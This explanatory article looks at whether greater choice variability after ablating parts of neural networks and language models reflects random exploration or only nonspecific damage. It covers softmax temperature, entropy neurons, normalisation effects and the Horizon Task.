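# Nonspecific damage mistaken for increased random exploration after ablation

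## What does it mean to say that ablation made a network explore at random?

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They replace that part's activity with a value that carries no information about the current input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. When the network's task is to choose among options, its choices may become more variable after the ablation. This can happen because the network has lost the information that made one option stand out, whether or not the ablated part had anything to do with exploration. Researchers can therefore be mistaken when they conclude from more variable choices that the part had been limiting random exploration.

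*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a set of psychology experiments rewritten as text prompts, includes a gambling task in which a language model chooses between two slot machines. In the example prompt, machine J has paid 15 and 11 dollars and machine F has paid 37 and 28, so F looks far better, with an average of 32.5 dollars against 13. Suppose that an intact model chooses J with a probability of 12%, and that ablating one component raises this to 27% (both percentages are invented for illustration). The model now picks the worse machine more than twice as often. The component may have restrained exploration, or the model may no longer be able to compare the payouts properly.

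### Exploration and exploitation

Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means trying something else because the result may improve later choices. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor to a new city who wonders whether to try an unfamiliar dish. If the dish is good, a visitor staying for months can order it many more times, but one who leaves tomorrow gains little from the discovery. Psychologists call the number of choices still to come the horizon.

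Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, distinguished two strategies. In directed exploration, a person favours an option for the information it offers, usually one they have tried less often. In random exploration, their choices become more variable and depend less on which option looks best, so they sometimes choose one they would otherwise have ignored. The casino prompt rules out the usual kind of directed exploration, because the model has seen two payouts from each machine and neither is less familiar.

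Choosing the worse machine is not by itself random exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, gave people a similar task and measured how often they chose the machine with the lower average. They measured random exploration as the increase in that frequency when people had six choices left instead of one. The comparison matters because variability is useful only if later choices can benefit from it. In the prompt quoted above, the model has one round left, so it can't use anything it learns from playing J. Extra choices of J in that version look more like error than exploration.

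### Softmax, temperature and entropy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token that could come next, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and T is the temperature. For example, if the only options are the two tokens that name the machines, with a logit of 2 for F and 0 for J, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution but does not change which option is most likely. As T approaches infinity, the probabilities become equal, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the option with the highest logit approaches 1.

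Output entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a choice between two options ranges from 0 bits, when one option is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Changing the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27 raises the entropy from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

Shrinking the gap between the two logits from 2 to 1 while keeping the temperature at 1 also gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With two options, softmax depends only on the gap divided by the temperature, so we can't tell from the output for this prompt which of them changed. In an ablation experiment, the temperature is a setting that the researcher applies after the network has computed the logits, so the ablation changes the logits but not the temperature. Saying that the ablation "raised the temperature" therefore means only that the new logits are closer together,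 and doesn't explain why.

Researchers nevertheless have good reason to associate flat distributions with exploration. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, discusses temperature sampling under the heading of exploration, along with entropy regularisation, which encourages a model to keep its probabilities spread out during training. In both cases an engineer introduces the variability on purpose and knows where it comes from. Inferring exploration from observed variability is less secure. *Mood and Risk-Taking as Momentum for Creativity* fits a temperature to people's choices among decks of cards and treats choices that depend little on the estimated values as exploration. But a participant who had failed to learn which decks were good would get a similar fitted temperature.

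Counting the options that a model tries has the same problem. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports how many different options language models have tried by the third and tenth turns of a gambling task. This count describes an intact model's behaviour reasonably well, but it would also rise in a network that no longer tracked the rewards and chose haphazardly.

### Transformers and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its output to this running vector, called the residual stream, so it carries information from the input and all the preceding blocks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which has 80 blocks and uses 8,192 numbers for each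 token.

The main components of a block are attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens in proportion. In the casino prompt, one head might carry the payout of 37 dollars to the position where the model has to name a machine. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. Before a component reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution changes the relative weight of the others. After the last block, the network normalises the stream once more and converts it into logits.

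A researcher can ablate a whole head or MLP block, a single neuron, or a feature, which is a direction in the space of possible activity. The researcher also chooses what replaces the original activity, and this choice can alter the result. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) sets the activity of selected heads to zero, whereas *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) substitutes their average activity. Either method affects more than its target. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains that later layers compute their own quantities from the output of earlier ones, so setting a head's output to zero changes the calculations in every layer after it.

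### The inference and its missing premise

The argument from ablation to exploration has three steps:

1. The researcher removed a component.
2. The network's choices became more variable.
3. Therefore the component had restrained random exploration.

The first two steps are observations. The third assumes that damage alone would not have produced the same change. Without that assumption, the experiment shows only that the intact network's consistency depended on the component in some way. This is a causal finding, but it does not identify the component's function.

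Neurologists have long known that a symptom that follows damage may not reveal what the damaged part did. In the recorded interview *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, Gregory described a radio that howls after someone takes a part out. The howl does not show that the part suppressed howling, because the remaining parts now form a different system in which each of them works differently. *Modeling and Theories of Pathophysiology and Physiology of the Basal Ganglia–Thalamic–Cortical System* describes an older comparison by the neurologist Francis Walsh. Broken teeth in a car's differential gear cause a clunking sound, but nobody would suppose that the gear exists to prevent clunking.

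Even an ablation with a specific effect can mislead. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran video games. Some removals stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to infer that there was a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carried out simple operations such as addition and had no special connection with any game.

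The inference is more tempting for exploration than for the radio, because variable choice, unlike howling, has a purpose. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that people and animals regulate their random exploration, increasing it when exploration is more valuable. So it is sensible to look for a component that restrains exploration in a network. But the hypothesis still needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* requires the same of causal accounts of a region's function in studies of brain damage.

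Nonspecific damage is a serious alternative explanation for more random choices after ablation. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles of Distributed Economic Choice* describes a small network that chose between offers of different value. The researchers silenced between 10% and 75% of the units in a layer, picking them at random rather than for any role in exploration. The network still worked, but it chose the better offer less reliably, especially when the choice was difficult, and larger lesions did more harm.

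Random ablations also harm language models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Llama-3-8B answered 77.8% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without worked examples. After the researchers ablated 1% of its heads at random, the score fell to 71.9%. Ablating the same share of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text, lowered it only to 76.7%. These results show that a component can matter to a choice without belonging to the group a researcher set out to study. Because they measure accuracy rather than entropy, they do not show that the answers became more evenly spread.

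Damage can even raise a score meant to measure an ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a text. Ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase this score. The paper suggests that the ablations made ordinary prediction worse, which left more room for context to improve it. Similarly, a rise in output entropy after ablation does not by itself show that the network is exploring more at random.

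### Three rival explanations

Nonspecific damage is a loss of performance that would also occur if many other components were disturbed equally strongly. With this kind of damage, the ablated network chooses machine J more often because its processing has deteriorated in general, and the ablated component has no special connection with value or exploration.

Specific value impairment is narrower, in that the network loses the ability to compute or use the options' values but keeps its other abilities. Demircan and colleagues provide a likely example. They had Llama 3 70B learn by trial and error which sequence of two choices led to the most reward. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a small number of active features, and found a feature in block 34 that tracked the temporal difference error. Reinforcement-learning algorithms update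 their value estimates using this error, which is the gap between the value the learner expected and the value the latest outcome implies.

When the researchers set that one feature to zero, Llama performed significantly worse and its choices were less like those of a value-learning algorithm. Switching off the feature in the same block that was least related to the error did not make the choices less like the algorithm's. Forcing the value-learning feature to a strongly negative value weakened later representations of value. Together, these results suggest that the feature is involved in learning about value, though a researcher who had looked only at how variable the choices were might have concluded that it restrains exploration.

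The third explanation is that exploration really changed. The network still computes the values and could still use them, but its choices follow them less closely, in a way that can help it learn later. Only this explanation supports the claim that the component restrained random exploration. The explanations can all be true at once, since one head may carry payouts, other numbers in the text, and a signal that affects how closely choices follow value.

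A standard model of choice shows how easily value impairment passes for exploration. Wang and Wilson describe a choice between a left and a right machine with the equation

ΔQ = ΔR + AΔI + b + n

A person chooses the right machine when ΔQ is above zero. ΔR is the difference in average reward, ΔI is the difference in information, and b is a preference for one side. The size of A represents directed exploration. The last term, n, is decision noise, and its spread, σ, represents random exploration. If the two machines are equally familiar and the person has no preference for either side, they choose right when ΔR + n is above zero.

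Suppose that an ablation halves the network's internal estimate of every reward difference and leaves the noise unchanged. The network chooses right when ½ΔR + n is above zero, which is the same condition as ΔR + 2n above zero. A researcher who fits the original equation to these choices will find that σ has doubled and will wrongly report a large increase in random exploration. More generally, Luo and colleagues point out that "randomness" in practice means whatever variation a model of behaviour leaves unexplained. Noisy learning and mistaken estimates can both add to it, even in someone who is trying to choose the best option every time.

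### The problem of sign

If a component generates random exploration, removing it should make choices less variable. An increase in variability therefore cannot be evidence that the component was a source of exploration. It can only suggest that the component restrained exploration, and damage would often be expected to increase variability too.

A fall in variability would be harder to attribute to damage, though damage could still cause one, because a damaged network may always answer "J" whatever the payouts are. Studies that look for a restraining component lack even this partial protection, because they look for a rise in variability, which nonspecific damage would often cause.

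The more often damage alone raises variability, the less an increase after ablation supports the claim that the component restrained exploration. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a component restrains exploration, and that ablating a component that does so would raise variability 90% of the time. If ablating a component with no such role would raise variability 80% of the time, an observed increase should raise the researcher's estimate from 10% to only about 11%. If it would do so just 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%. Ablating a single component does not let the researcher estimate how often ablating components without that role raises variability.

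## Why does damage often flatten a network's output?

An ablation can flatten a network's output by bringing the logits closer together, which can happen in several ways. It may remove evidence that favoured one option, or increase the residual stream's norm so that the final normalisation shrinks every logit. It may also leave the network predicting whatever tokens are common in ordinary text. The same mechanisms can work in reverse, so some damage makes a network more certain.

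### Lost evidence

A transformer computes logits by multiplying the normalised residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so if we hold the normalisation fixed, each logit is a sum of their contributions, and so is the gap between two logits.

Suppose that in the casino prompt the logit of F exceeds that of J by 3, and that half of this gap comes from a head that carries the 37-dollar payout to the final position. The intact model chooses F with a probability of 95%, and its output entropy is 0.19 nats. (Nats are the units of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69 nats.) Ablating the head leaves a gap of 1.5, so the probability of F falls to 82% and the entropy rises to 0.48 nats. Setting the intact model's temperature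 to 2 also reduces the gap to 1.5 and gives the same probabilities.

If the ablated head had favoured J, the gap would have grown. But training adjusts the components so that together they favour the right token, at least on familiar kinds of input. When their total contribution to the gap is positive, their average contribution is too, so removing a random component shrinks the gap on average.

Information theory seems to give a more general reason to expect flattening, but the argument assumes an ideal predictor. Extra information can't increase such a predictor's average uncertainty, so losing the payouts would leave it less certain on average, or at best equally certain. An ablated network doesn't meet that assumption, because training fitted its later layers to work with the component in place. Those layers get no signal that evidence is missing, so they may still produce a confident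 answer from what remains.

### Rescaling through the final normalisation

LayerNorm, a normalisation step, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned constants. The division matters most here because it makes every logit depend on the length of the residual stream vector.

A residual stream might have two perpendicular parts. The first has length 3 and determines the logits. The second has length 4 and lies in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The total length is 5, so after normalisation the first part has 3/5 of the standard length. If an ablation removes the second part, the first part takes up the full standard length and every logit grows by a factor of 5/3. A logit gap of 3 becomes 5, the probability of F rises from 95% to 99%, and the entropy falls from 0.19 to 0.04 nats.

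An ablation can instead double the total length without changing the useful part. Normalisation then halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. This can happen when the ablated component had been cancelling large outputs from other components. Normalisation can also offset part of the damage, which is a form of self-repair.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in language models that work through this rescaling. These "entropy neurons" are in the last MLP block and have large output weights, but they directly add nearly the same amount to every token's logit, and softmax ignores a constant added to all the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. About a dozen of the 768 directions barely affect the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively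 to those.

To separate a neuron's direct effect from its effect through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average:

x₋ᵢ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ

Here x is the final residual stream, nᵢ is the neuron's activation, n̄ᵢ is its average and wᵢ is its vector of output weights. They then measured the absolute change in the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. This is the total effect. For the direct effect, they repeated the calculation but kept the denominator of the normalisation at its value from before the ablation. The fraction of the effect that passes through normalisation is then

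1 − direct effect / total effect

They compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly selected neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects of the random neurons did not differ significantly. The two effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total, so freezing the normalisation would have hidden most of what these neurons do. They also found entropy neurons in several model families, including in LLaMA2 7B.

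Their clearest result on entropy comes from giving GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model became much more confident during the repetition. When they stopped one entropy neuron, number 2378 in layer 11, from rising above its average activation in the first half, the output entropy fell by up to 70%. The same intervention on two other entropy neurons raised it slightly. So even neurons selected by the same criteria can move entropy in different directions, and the largest effect made the output less flat.

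Ablating neuron 2378 makes the model's output more certain, as we would expect if the neuron produced random exploration. But Stolfo and colleagues describe its function as hedging. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. No later choice benefits from the uncertainty it adds, so a more certain output after ablation doesn't establish that a component produces exploration.

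Later work supports the normalisation mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying scale in GPT-2's normalisation steps with fixed numbers and retrained the models briefly. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on it in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Disabling the entropy neurons may have contributed, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other factors did too, because confidence increased so much.

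Other evidence shows that entropy neurons do more than rescale the logits. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The intact Phi-1.5 model completed this with "English". After the researchers set 12 entropy neurons to their average activations, it answered "Japanese". They always took the most likely token, and rescaling all the logits equally cannot change which token that is, so the ablation must also have changed the ranking.

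The change was rare, however. Phi-1.5 switched to the answer in the prompt on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given neither that answer nor the learned one, compared with an average of 0.3% when the researchers ablated random sets of 12 other neurons. It switched on 0.4% of the prompts where it had originally given the learned answer, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

### Falling back on common tokens

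When a language model has little information about the next token, it can still predict that common tokens are more likely than rare ones. If it used frequency alone, it would produce the unigram distribution, in which each token's probability is its share of the training text. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that outputs with higher entropy tended to be closer to the unigram distribution. They also found "token-frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

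One of these neurons made the output less certain and moved it towards the unigram distribution, but unexpectedly did so by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) also reports neurons that boost rare tokens and others that suppress them. An ablation could therefore make a model's vocabulary more or less varied, depending on which neurons it removes.

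Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced this reliance on frequency to a single direction in the unembedding matrix. They write the model's output as

P(w | context) ∝ p(w)^λ · L(w)

where p(w) is the unigram probability of token w, L(w) is the support it receives from the context, and λ measures how strongly the output depends on frequency. At λ = 0 frequency has no influence, and a negative λ suppresses common tokens. If L(w) becomes the same for every token, only p(w)^λ remains.

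In 200 encyclopedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell as the model read further. Shuffling the tokens in each passage kept λ high in the small Llama model tested. Joining two unrelated passages made λ jump at the join and then decline again. These experiments removed information from the input and left the network intact, so they do not show that an ablation would also raise λ. But an ablation that weakens the contribution of the context would leave the output closer to the unigram distribution even if λ did not change.

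This fallback may not make the two machines equally likely. Suppose the token J is three times as common as F in the training text, λ is 1, and the context has no influence. The model then chooses J 75% of the time, whatever the payouts are. Swapping the machines' names would reveal this bias.

Entropy over the whole vocabulary can rise without any change in the relative probabilities of F and J. An intact model might give F 95% and J 5%. If damage moves 40% of the total probability to words such as "the", leaving F with 57% and J with 3%, F is still 19 times as likely as J. A researcher therefore needs to report whether they measured entropy over the whole vocabulary or only over F and J.

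Damage can also make predictions more varied by removing a model's reliance on common tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied a few positions in the final vector that have extreme values on most inputs. They set these positions to zero in eight models and collected one prediction for each of 50,000 texts. In Llama 3 8B, zeroing 12 positions reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and increased the number of different predicted tokens from 8,034 to 12,030. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen positions had almost no effect.

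Macocco and colleagues show that in most of the models the extreme positions promote frequent tokens. Ablating these positions made the output more varied and the random control did not, so it would be easy to conclude mistakenly that they limit exploration. The number of different tokens also measures variety across texts, so it can't be used to judge how uncertain the model was about any one text. In another model, stable-12b, the same ablation reduced that number from 8,029 to 1,821, although accuracy fell there as well.

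### When damage sharpens or collapses the output

Macocco and colleagues also tried the reverse ablation, keeping only the extreme positions and setting everything else to zero. After this damage, the model opt-13b predicted the same token, "I", for 46,181 of the 50,000 texts.

A mathematical account by Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains how removing a few components can have a similar effect on a choice between two answers. It treats the network's output as a fixed part plus a sum of contributions that depend on the input. A single number, the margin, determines the decision by its sign. Consider two inputs whose margins have opposite signs, g₁ > 0 > g₂. Deleting a set of components gives both inputs the same margin, (g₁ + g₂)/2, if and only if two conditions hold:

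1. The deleted components had shifted the two margins by equal amounts in opposite directions.
2. Nothing that remains in the network distinguishes the two inputs.

For example, suppose the margin is the logit of F minus the logit of J. On one prompt F is the better machine and the margin is 5. On another, J is better and the margin is −1. If the deleted components contributed 3 to the first margin and −3 to the second, both margins become 2 after the ablation. The model now chooses F with 88% probability on both prompts. On the first prompt the entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.37 nats. On the second it falls from 0.58 to 0.37 nats, because the model now prefers the wrong machine more strongly than it preferred the right one before.

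These conditions are exact equalities, which real networks meet only approximately. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, an approximate version of the criterion held for about one pair of inputs in ten. Collapse occurred about four times as often, so the criterion is sufficient for collapse but not necessary.

Other kinds of damage move probability towards particular alternatives. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures. Depending on the layer and the amount of noise, the model gave related words, unrelated words, invented words or no usable name. These results show that damage need not make all wrong answers equally common, although classifying the answers doesn't measure how evenly the model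 spread its probability.

Even an undamaged model can collapse if its input is unusual enough. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pythia-410M repeatedly replaced the tokens in a ring, seeing only the near neighbours of the token being replaced. At a very low temperature, newlines filled 74% of the ring. Adding one start-of-text token to the model's input cut this to 24%. An ablation can likewise give later layers input unlike any they normally receive, although this experiment doesn't show how often that leads to collapse.

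If damage makes different outputs collapse towards a common default, entropy should rise on prompts where the intact model's entropy was below the default's and fall where it was above. By contrast, a higher temperature raises entropy on every prompt unless the options are already equally likely. A researcher can test this by grouping prompts by the intact model's entropy and measuring the change in each group.

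A study that uses only easy prompts, such as the casino prompt, will tend to miss the falls in entropy, because a nearly certain model can't become much more certain. If entropy falls on some prompts, that is evidence against a uniform increase in temperature, but it doesn't show whether the damage was nonspecific or impaired value in particular. If entropy only rises, damage is still possible, because lost evidence and rescaling can raise entropy on every prompt tested.

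### Confidence after pruning and compression

Studies of language models compressed to make them cheaper show that flattening is far from universal. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, while quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Both alter much more of the network than a typical ablation does, and the studies measured confidence in one answer, which is not the same as output entropy.

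*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that removing attention layers can make a model overconfident or underconfident while leaving its accuracy similar. As more layers were removed, the match between confidence and accuracy fluctuated, sometimes much more than accuracy did, rather than steadily worsening.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examined questions that a model could answer before compression but not afterwards. Compressed models often stayed confident in their wrong answers. When weights were reduced to two bits, confidence on these questions fell almost to zero under two quantisation methods but stayed around 0.4 under a third. Confidence dropped sharply only in some badly damaged models, after accuracy had deteriorated. A researcher who relied on entropy to detect damage could therefore miss a substantial loss of knowledge.

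The effect may also depend on which layers are damaged. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) converted the state after each layer of intact models into a provisional prediction. The entropy of these predictions rose when more tokens became plausible candidates and fell when the candidates narrowed. Removing a layer that narrows the candidates might therefore flatten the final output, and removing one that adds candidates might sharpen it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers and concluded that the second half of the network mainly refines the output distribution using information the first half has already gathered. If so, ablation in a late layer could change the output's certainty without removing much of the information behind it.

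### Comparing the ablated output with a higher temperature

Two different outputs can have the same entropy. Suppose the casino adds a third machine, K, and the intact model's logits for F, J and K are 3, 1 and 0. A temperature of 2 changes them to 1.5, 0.5 and 0. An ablation might instead produce 1.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives the same entropy but makes K more likely than J.

| Output | Logits (F, J, K) | Probability of F | Probability of J | Probability of K | Entropy (nats) |
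|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3, 1, 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.52 |
| Intact at temperature 2 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.91 |
| Ablated | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 0.91 |

The ablated network now prefers K to J, which no positive temperature could bring about. A researcher can look for changes of this kind by finding the temperature at which the intact model comes closest to the ablated one. The usual measure of the remaining difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

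D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Here P is the ablated output and Q is the intact model's output at temperature T. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record the intact logits and the ablated probabilities for the same prompts.
2. Find the value of T that makes the divergence as small as possible.
3. Report the divergence that remains, and check whether the options have changed rank.

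Engineers use a similar procedure to correct overconfident models. They choose the temperature that minimises the model's cross-entropy on a dataset with known answers (*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, 2026). The comparison described here uses the ablated model's probabilities instead of known answers.

In the three-machine example, the best temperature is about 2.29, which gives F, J and K probabilities of 59%, 25% and 16%. The KL divergence from the ablated output falls from 0.24 nats at temperature 1 to 0.04 nats at this temperature. A change in temperature therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the divergence, even though the ablation reversed the order of J and K. A small remaining divergence can include an important change like this reversal, so the ranking should be checked separately.

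With two options, some temperature exactly reproduces the ablated output on any single prompt, as long as the same option stays ahead. Fitting one temperature to many prompts is therefore more informative. If an ablation halves every logit gap, a temperature of 2 fits all the prompts. If it instead subtracts 1.5 from every gap, then gaps of 6, 3 and 1 become 4.5, 1.5 and −0.5. A temperature of 1.33 fits the first and 2 fits the second, but no positive temperature fits the third, because the preferred option has changed.

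Adjusting a pruned model's temperature can correct its overall confidence but can't restore the distinctions between answers that pruning removed. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) removed part of the image information from models that answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. Fitting a temperature to each pruned model brought its average confidence much closer to its accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.801 in the unpruned model but only 0.674 under one pruning method, and refitting the temperature left that score unchanged. Most of the errors were "no" answers to questions about objects that were present. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) makes the same point about temperature in pruned language models.

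A close match to a higher temperature is not evidence of exploration, because damage can also scale all the logits by the same factor. Halving all the evidence does this, and so does doubling the length of the residual stream. In both cases, the KL divergence is zero once the temperature is fitted.

A poor match doesn't rule out exploration either. One standard exploration rule chooses the best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options. If a network with logits of 3, 1 and 0 for F, J and K picks at random 30% of the time, it chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. No temperature can make J and K equally likely while keeping F ahead, so the best fit still leaves a divergence of about 0.02 nats. A network that explores more when it has more choices left would also need different temperatures for different prompts.

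## Which behavioural tests separate exploration from error?

Exploration is useful only if it can improve later choices, so a network that explores should choose more variably when it has more choices left. Errors caused by damage have no obvious link to the number of choices left. The Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, tests for this difference by varying that number. It gives better evidence than output entropy or the rate of worse choices, but damage can also alter its result, so researchers need to combine it with other measures.

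### Why the rate of worse choices isn't enough

In a softmax model of a choice between two machines, the probability of choosing the better one is

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔR / T))

Here ΔR is the difference between the machines' average rewards, β is the sensitivity to value (how strongly that difference affects the choice), and T is the temperature. Only the ratio of β to T matters, so halving β produces the same choice curve as doubling T, and a researcher can't distinguish the two changes by collecting more choices of this kind. Output entropy and the rate of worse choices don't distinguish them either, because both depend on the same probabilities.

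A test can distinguish a weaker reward signal from more noise when something besides reward affects the choice. In Wang and Wilson's model, a player also has an information bonus, A, and a preference for one side, b. If an ablation halves only the reward signal, the fitted values of A, b and the noise all double, because the model measures them relative to reward. If the ablation doubles only the noise, A and b stay the same. This comparison helps only if the network had a measurable information bonus or side preference before the ablation, and the ablation might also change either of them directly.

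Directed and random exploration can produce the same rate of worse choices. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people, language models and standard algorithms choose between two machines for ten rounds. One algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), explores in a directed way by adding a bonus to options it has tried less often. Another, epsilon-greedy, picks at random on a fixed share of rounds. Both algorithms chose the machine with the higher average so far 91% of the time, and people did so 89% of the time.

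Fitting a choice model doesn't fully separate exploration from error. When Zhang and colleagues increased the bonus that the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm gives to less familiar options, the fitted model's estimate of random exploration rose. UCB is deterministic, so the increase came from directed exploration that the model had failed to capture.

In people, response times can partly show why choices became more variable. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Choices become more variable if the reward signal weakens, the noise grows or the threshold falls, and choices alone can't distinguish these causes. Response times can separate a lower threshold from a lower signal-to-noise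 ratio, but they can't show whether the signal or the noise changed. Feng and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for most of the increase in variability when people had more choices left. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes the reduced random exploration of older adults to the threshold.

A transformer passes every token through the same blocks, however difficult the choice is, so the time it takes to name a machine does not provide comparable evidence.

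### The Horizon Task step by step

In the version that Luo and colleagues describe, a game has four steps:

1. The computer sets the average payouts of two machines. One average is 40 or 60 points, and the other differs from it by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30. Individual payouts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8.
2. The player makes four forced choices, in which the computer dictates the machine. In equal-information games, the player sees two payouts from each machine. In unequal-information games, they see one payout from one machine and three from the other.
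3. The player chooses freely, once in a short game and six times in a long one. They know the length of the game from the start.
4. The researcher compares the first free choice in short and long games.

At that first free choice, the player has the same amount of information in short and long games, and only the number of remaining choices differs. In equal-information games, neither machine is more informative, so the researcher measures random exploration by how much more often players in long games choose the machine with the lower average. In unequal-information games, the researcher measures directed exploration by how much more often players in long games choose the machine seen only once.

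The short games provide a baseline that, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, controls for individual differences in how variable people's choices are. It reports that the drug atomoxetine reduced the rise in noise from short to long games. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* used the same comparison and found that magnetic stimulation of that region affected directed but not random exploration. Both papers based their conclusions on how the intervention changed the difference between short and long games, rather than on overall variability.

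A researcher could run the task on an ablated language model and vary only the number of remaining rounds stated in the prompt. The researcher would first need to confirm that the intact model responds to this number, because if its choices are equally variable at both horizons, the ablation has no horizon effect to change.

Damage could still affect long games more than short ones. Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is harder to work out when more choices remain, so calculation errors may be more common in long games. Damage could also stop the network from reading the number of rounds, which would remove the horizon effect even if the ablated component had no part in controlling variability.

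### Is the extra variability really random?

Luo and colleagues combined data from 169,376 Horizon Task games played by 1,392 people. The fitted noise was higher in long games than in short ones, as in earlier studies. But the standard choice model has only three parameters, so it might fit a complicated pattern as noise. To test this, the researchers trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice.

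The networks fitted the choices better. Luo and colleagues measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's loss / null model's loss)

The null model gives the same probabilities on every trial, based on how often people chose the machine on the right. A model that scores zero does no better than the null model. The standard choice model scored 0.22 and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39.

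Networks given each player's identity predicted 81.9% of choices in short games and 75.9% in long games. This gap of 6.0 percentage points was almost the same as the 6.1 points for the standard model fitted to each person separately. If the extra variability in long games had been a pattern that the standard model missed, the networks should have predicted long games almost as well as short ones.

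The gap narrowed when the researchers used only each person's first game, from 11.3 points with the standard model to 7.5 with the networks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks had recovered some structure in long-game choices. But in this analysis the networks predicted both kinds of game less accurately than the standard model. The gap narrowed because their accuracy fell more in short games, so this is weak evidence of hidden structure.

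The study shows that the standard model's simplicity can't explain the whole horizon effect. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the remaining variability is truly random, because they had no record of where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were.

### Repeating the same choice

Wang and Wilson measured how much of the variability depends on the game itself by showing people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If a person chooses the lower-average machine with probability p and the two choices are independent, the probability that they differ is

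P(different) = 2p(1 − p)

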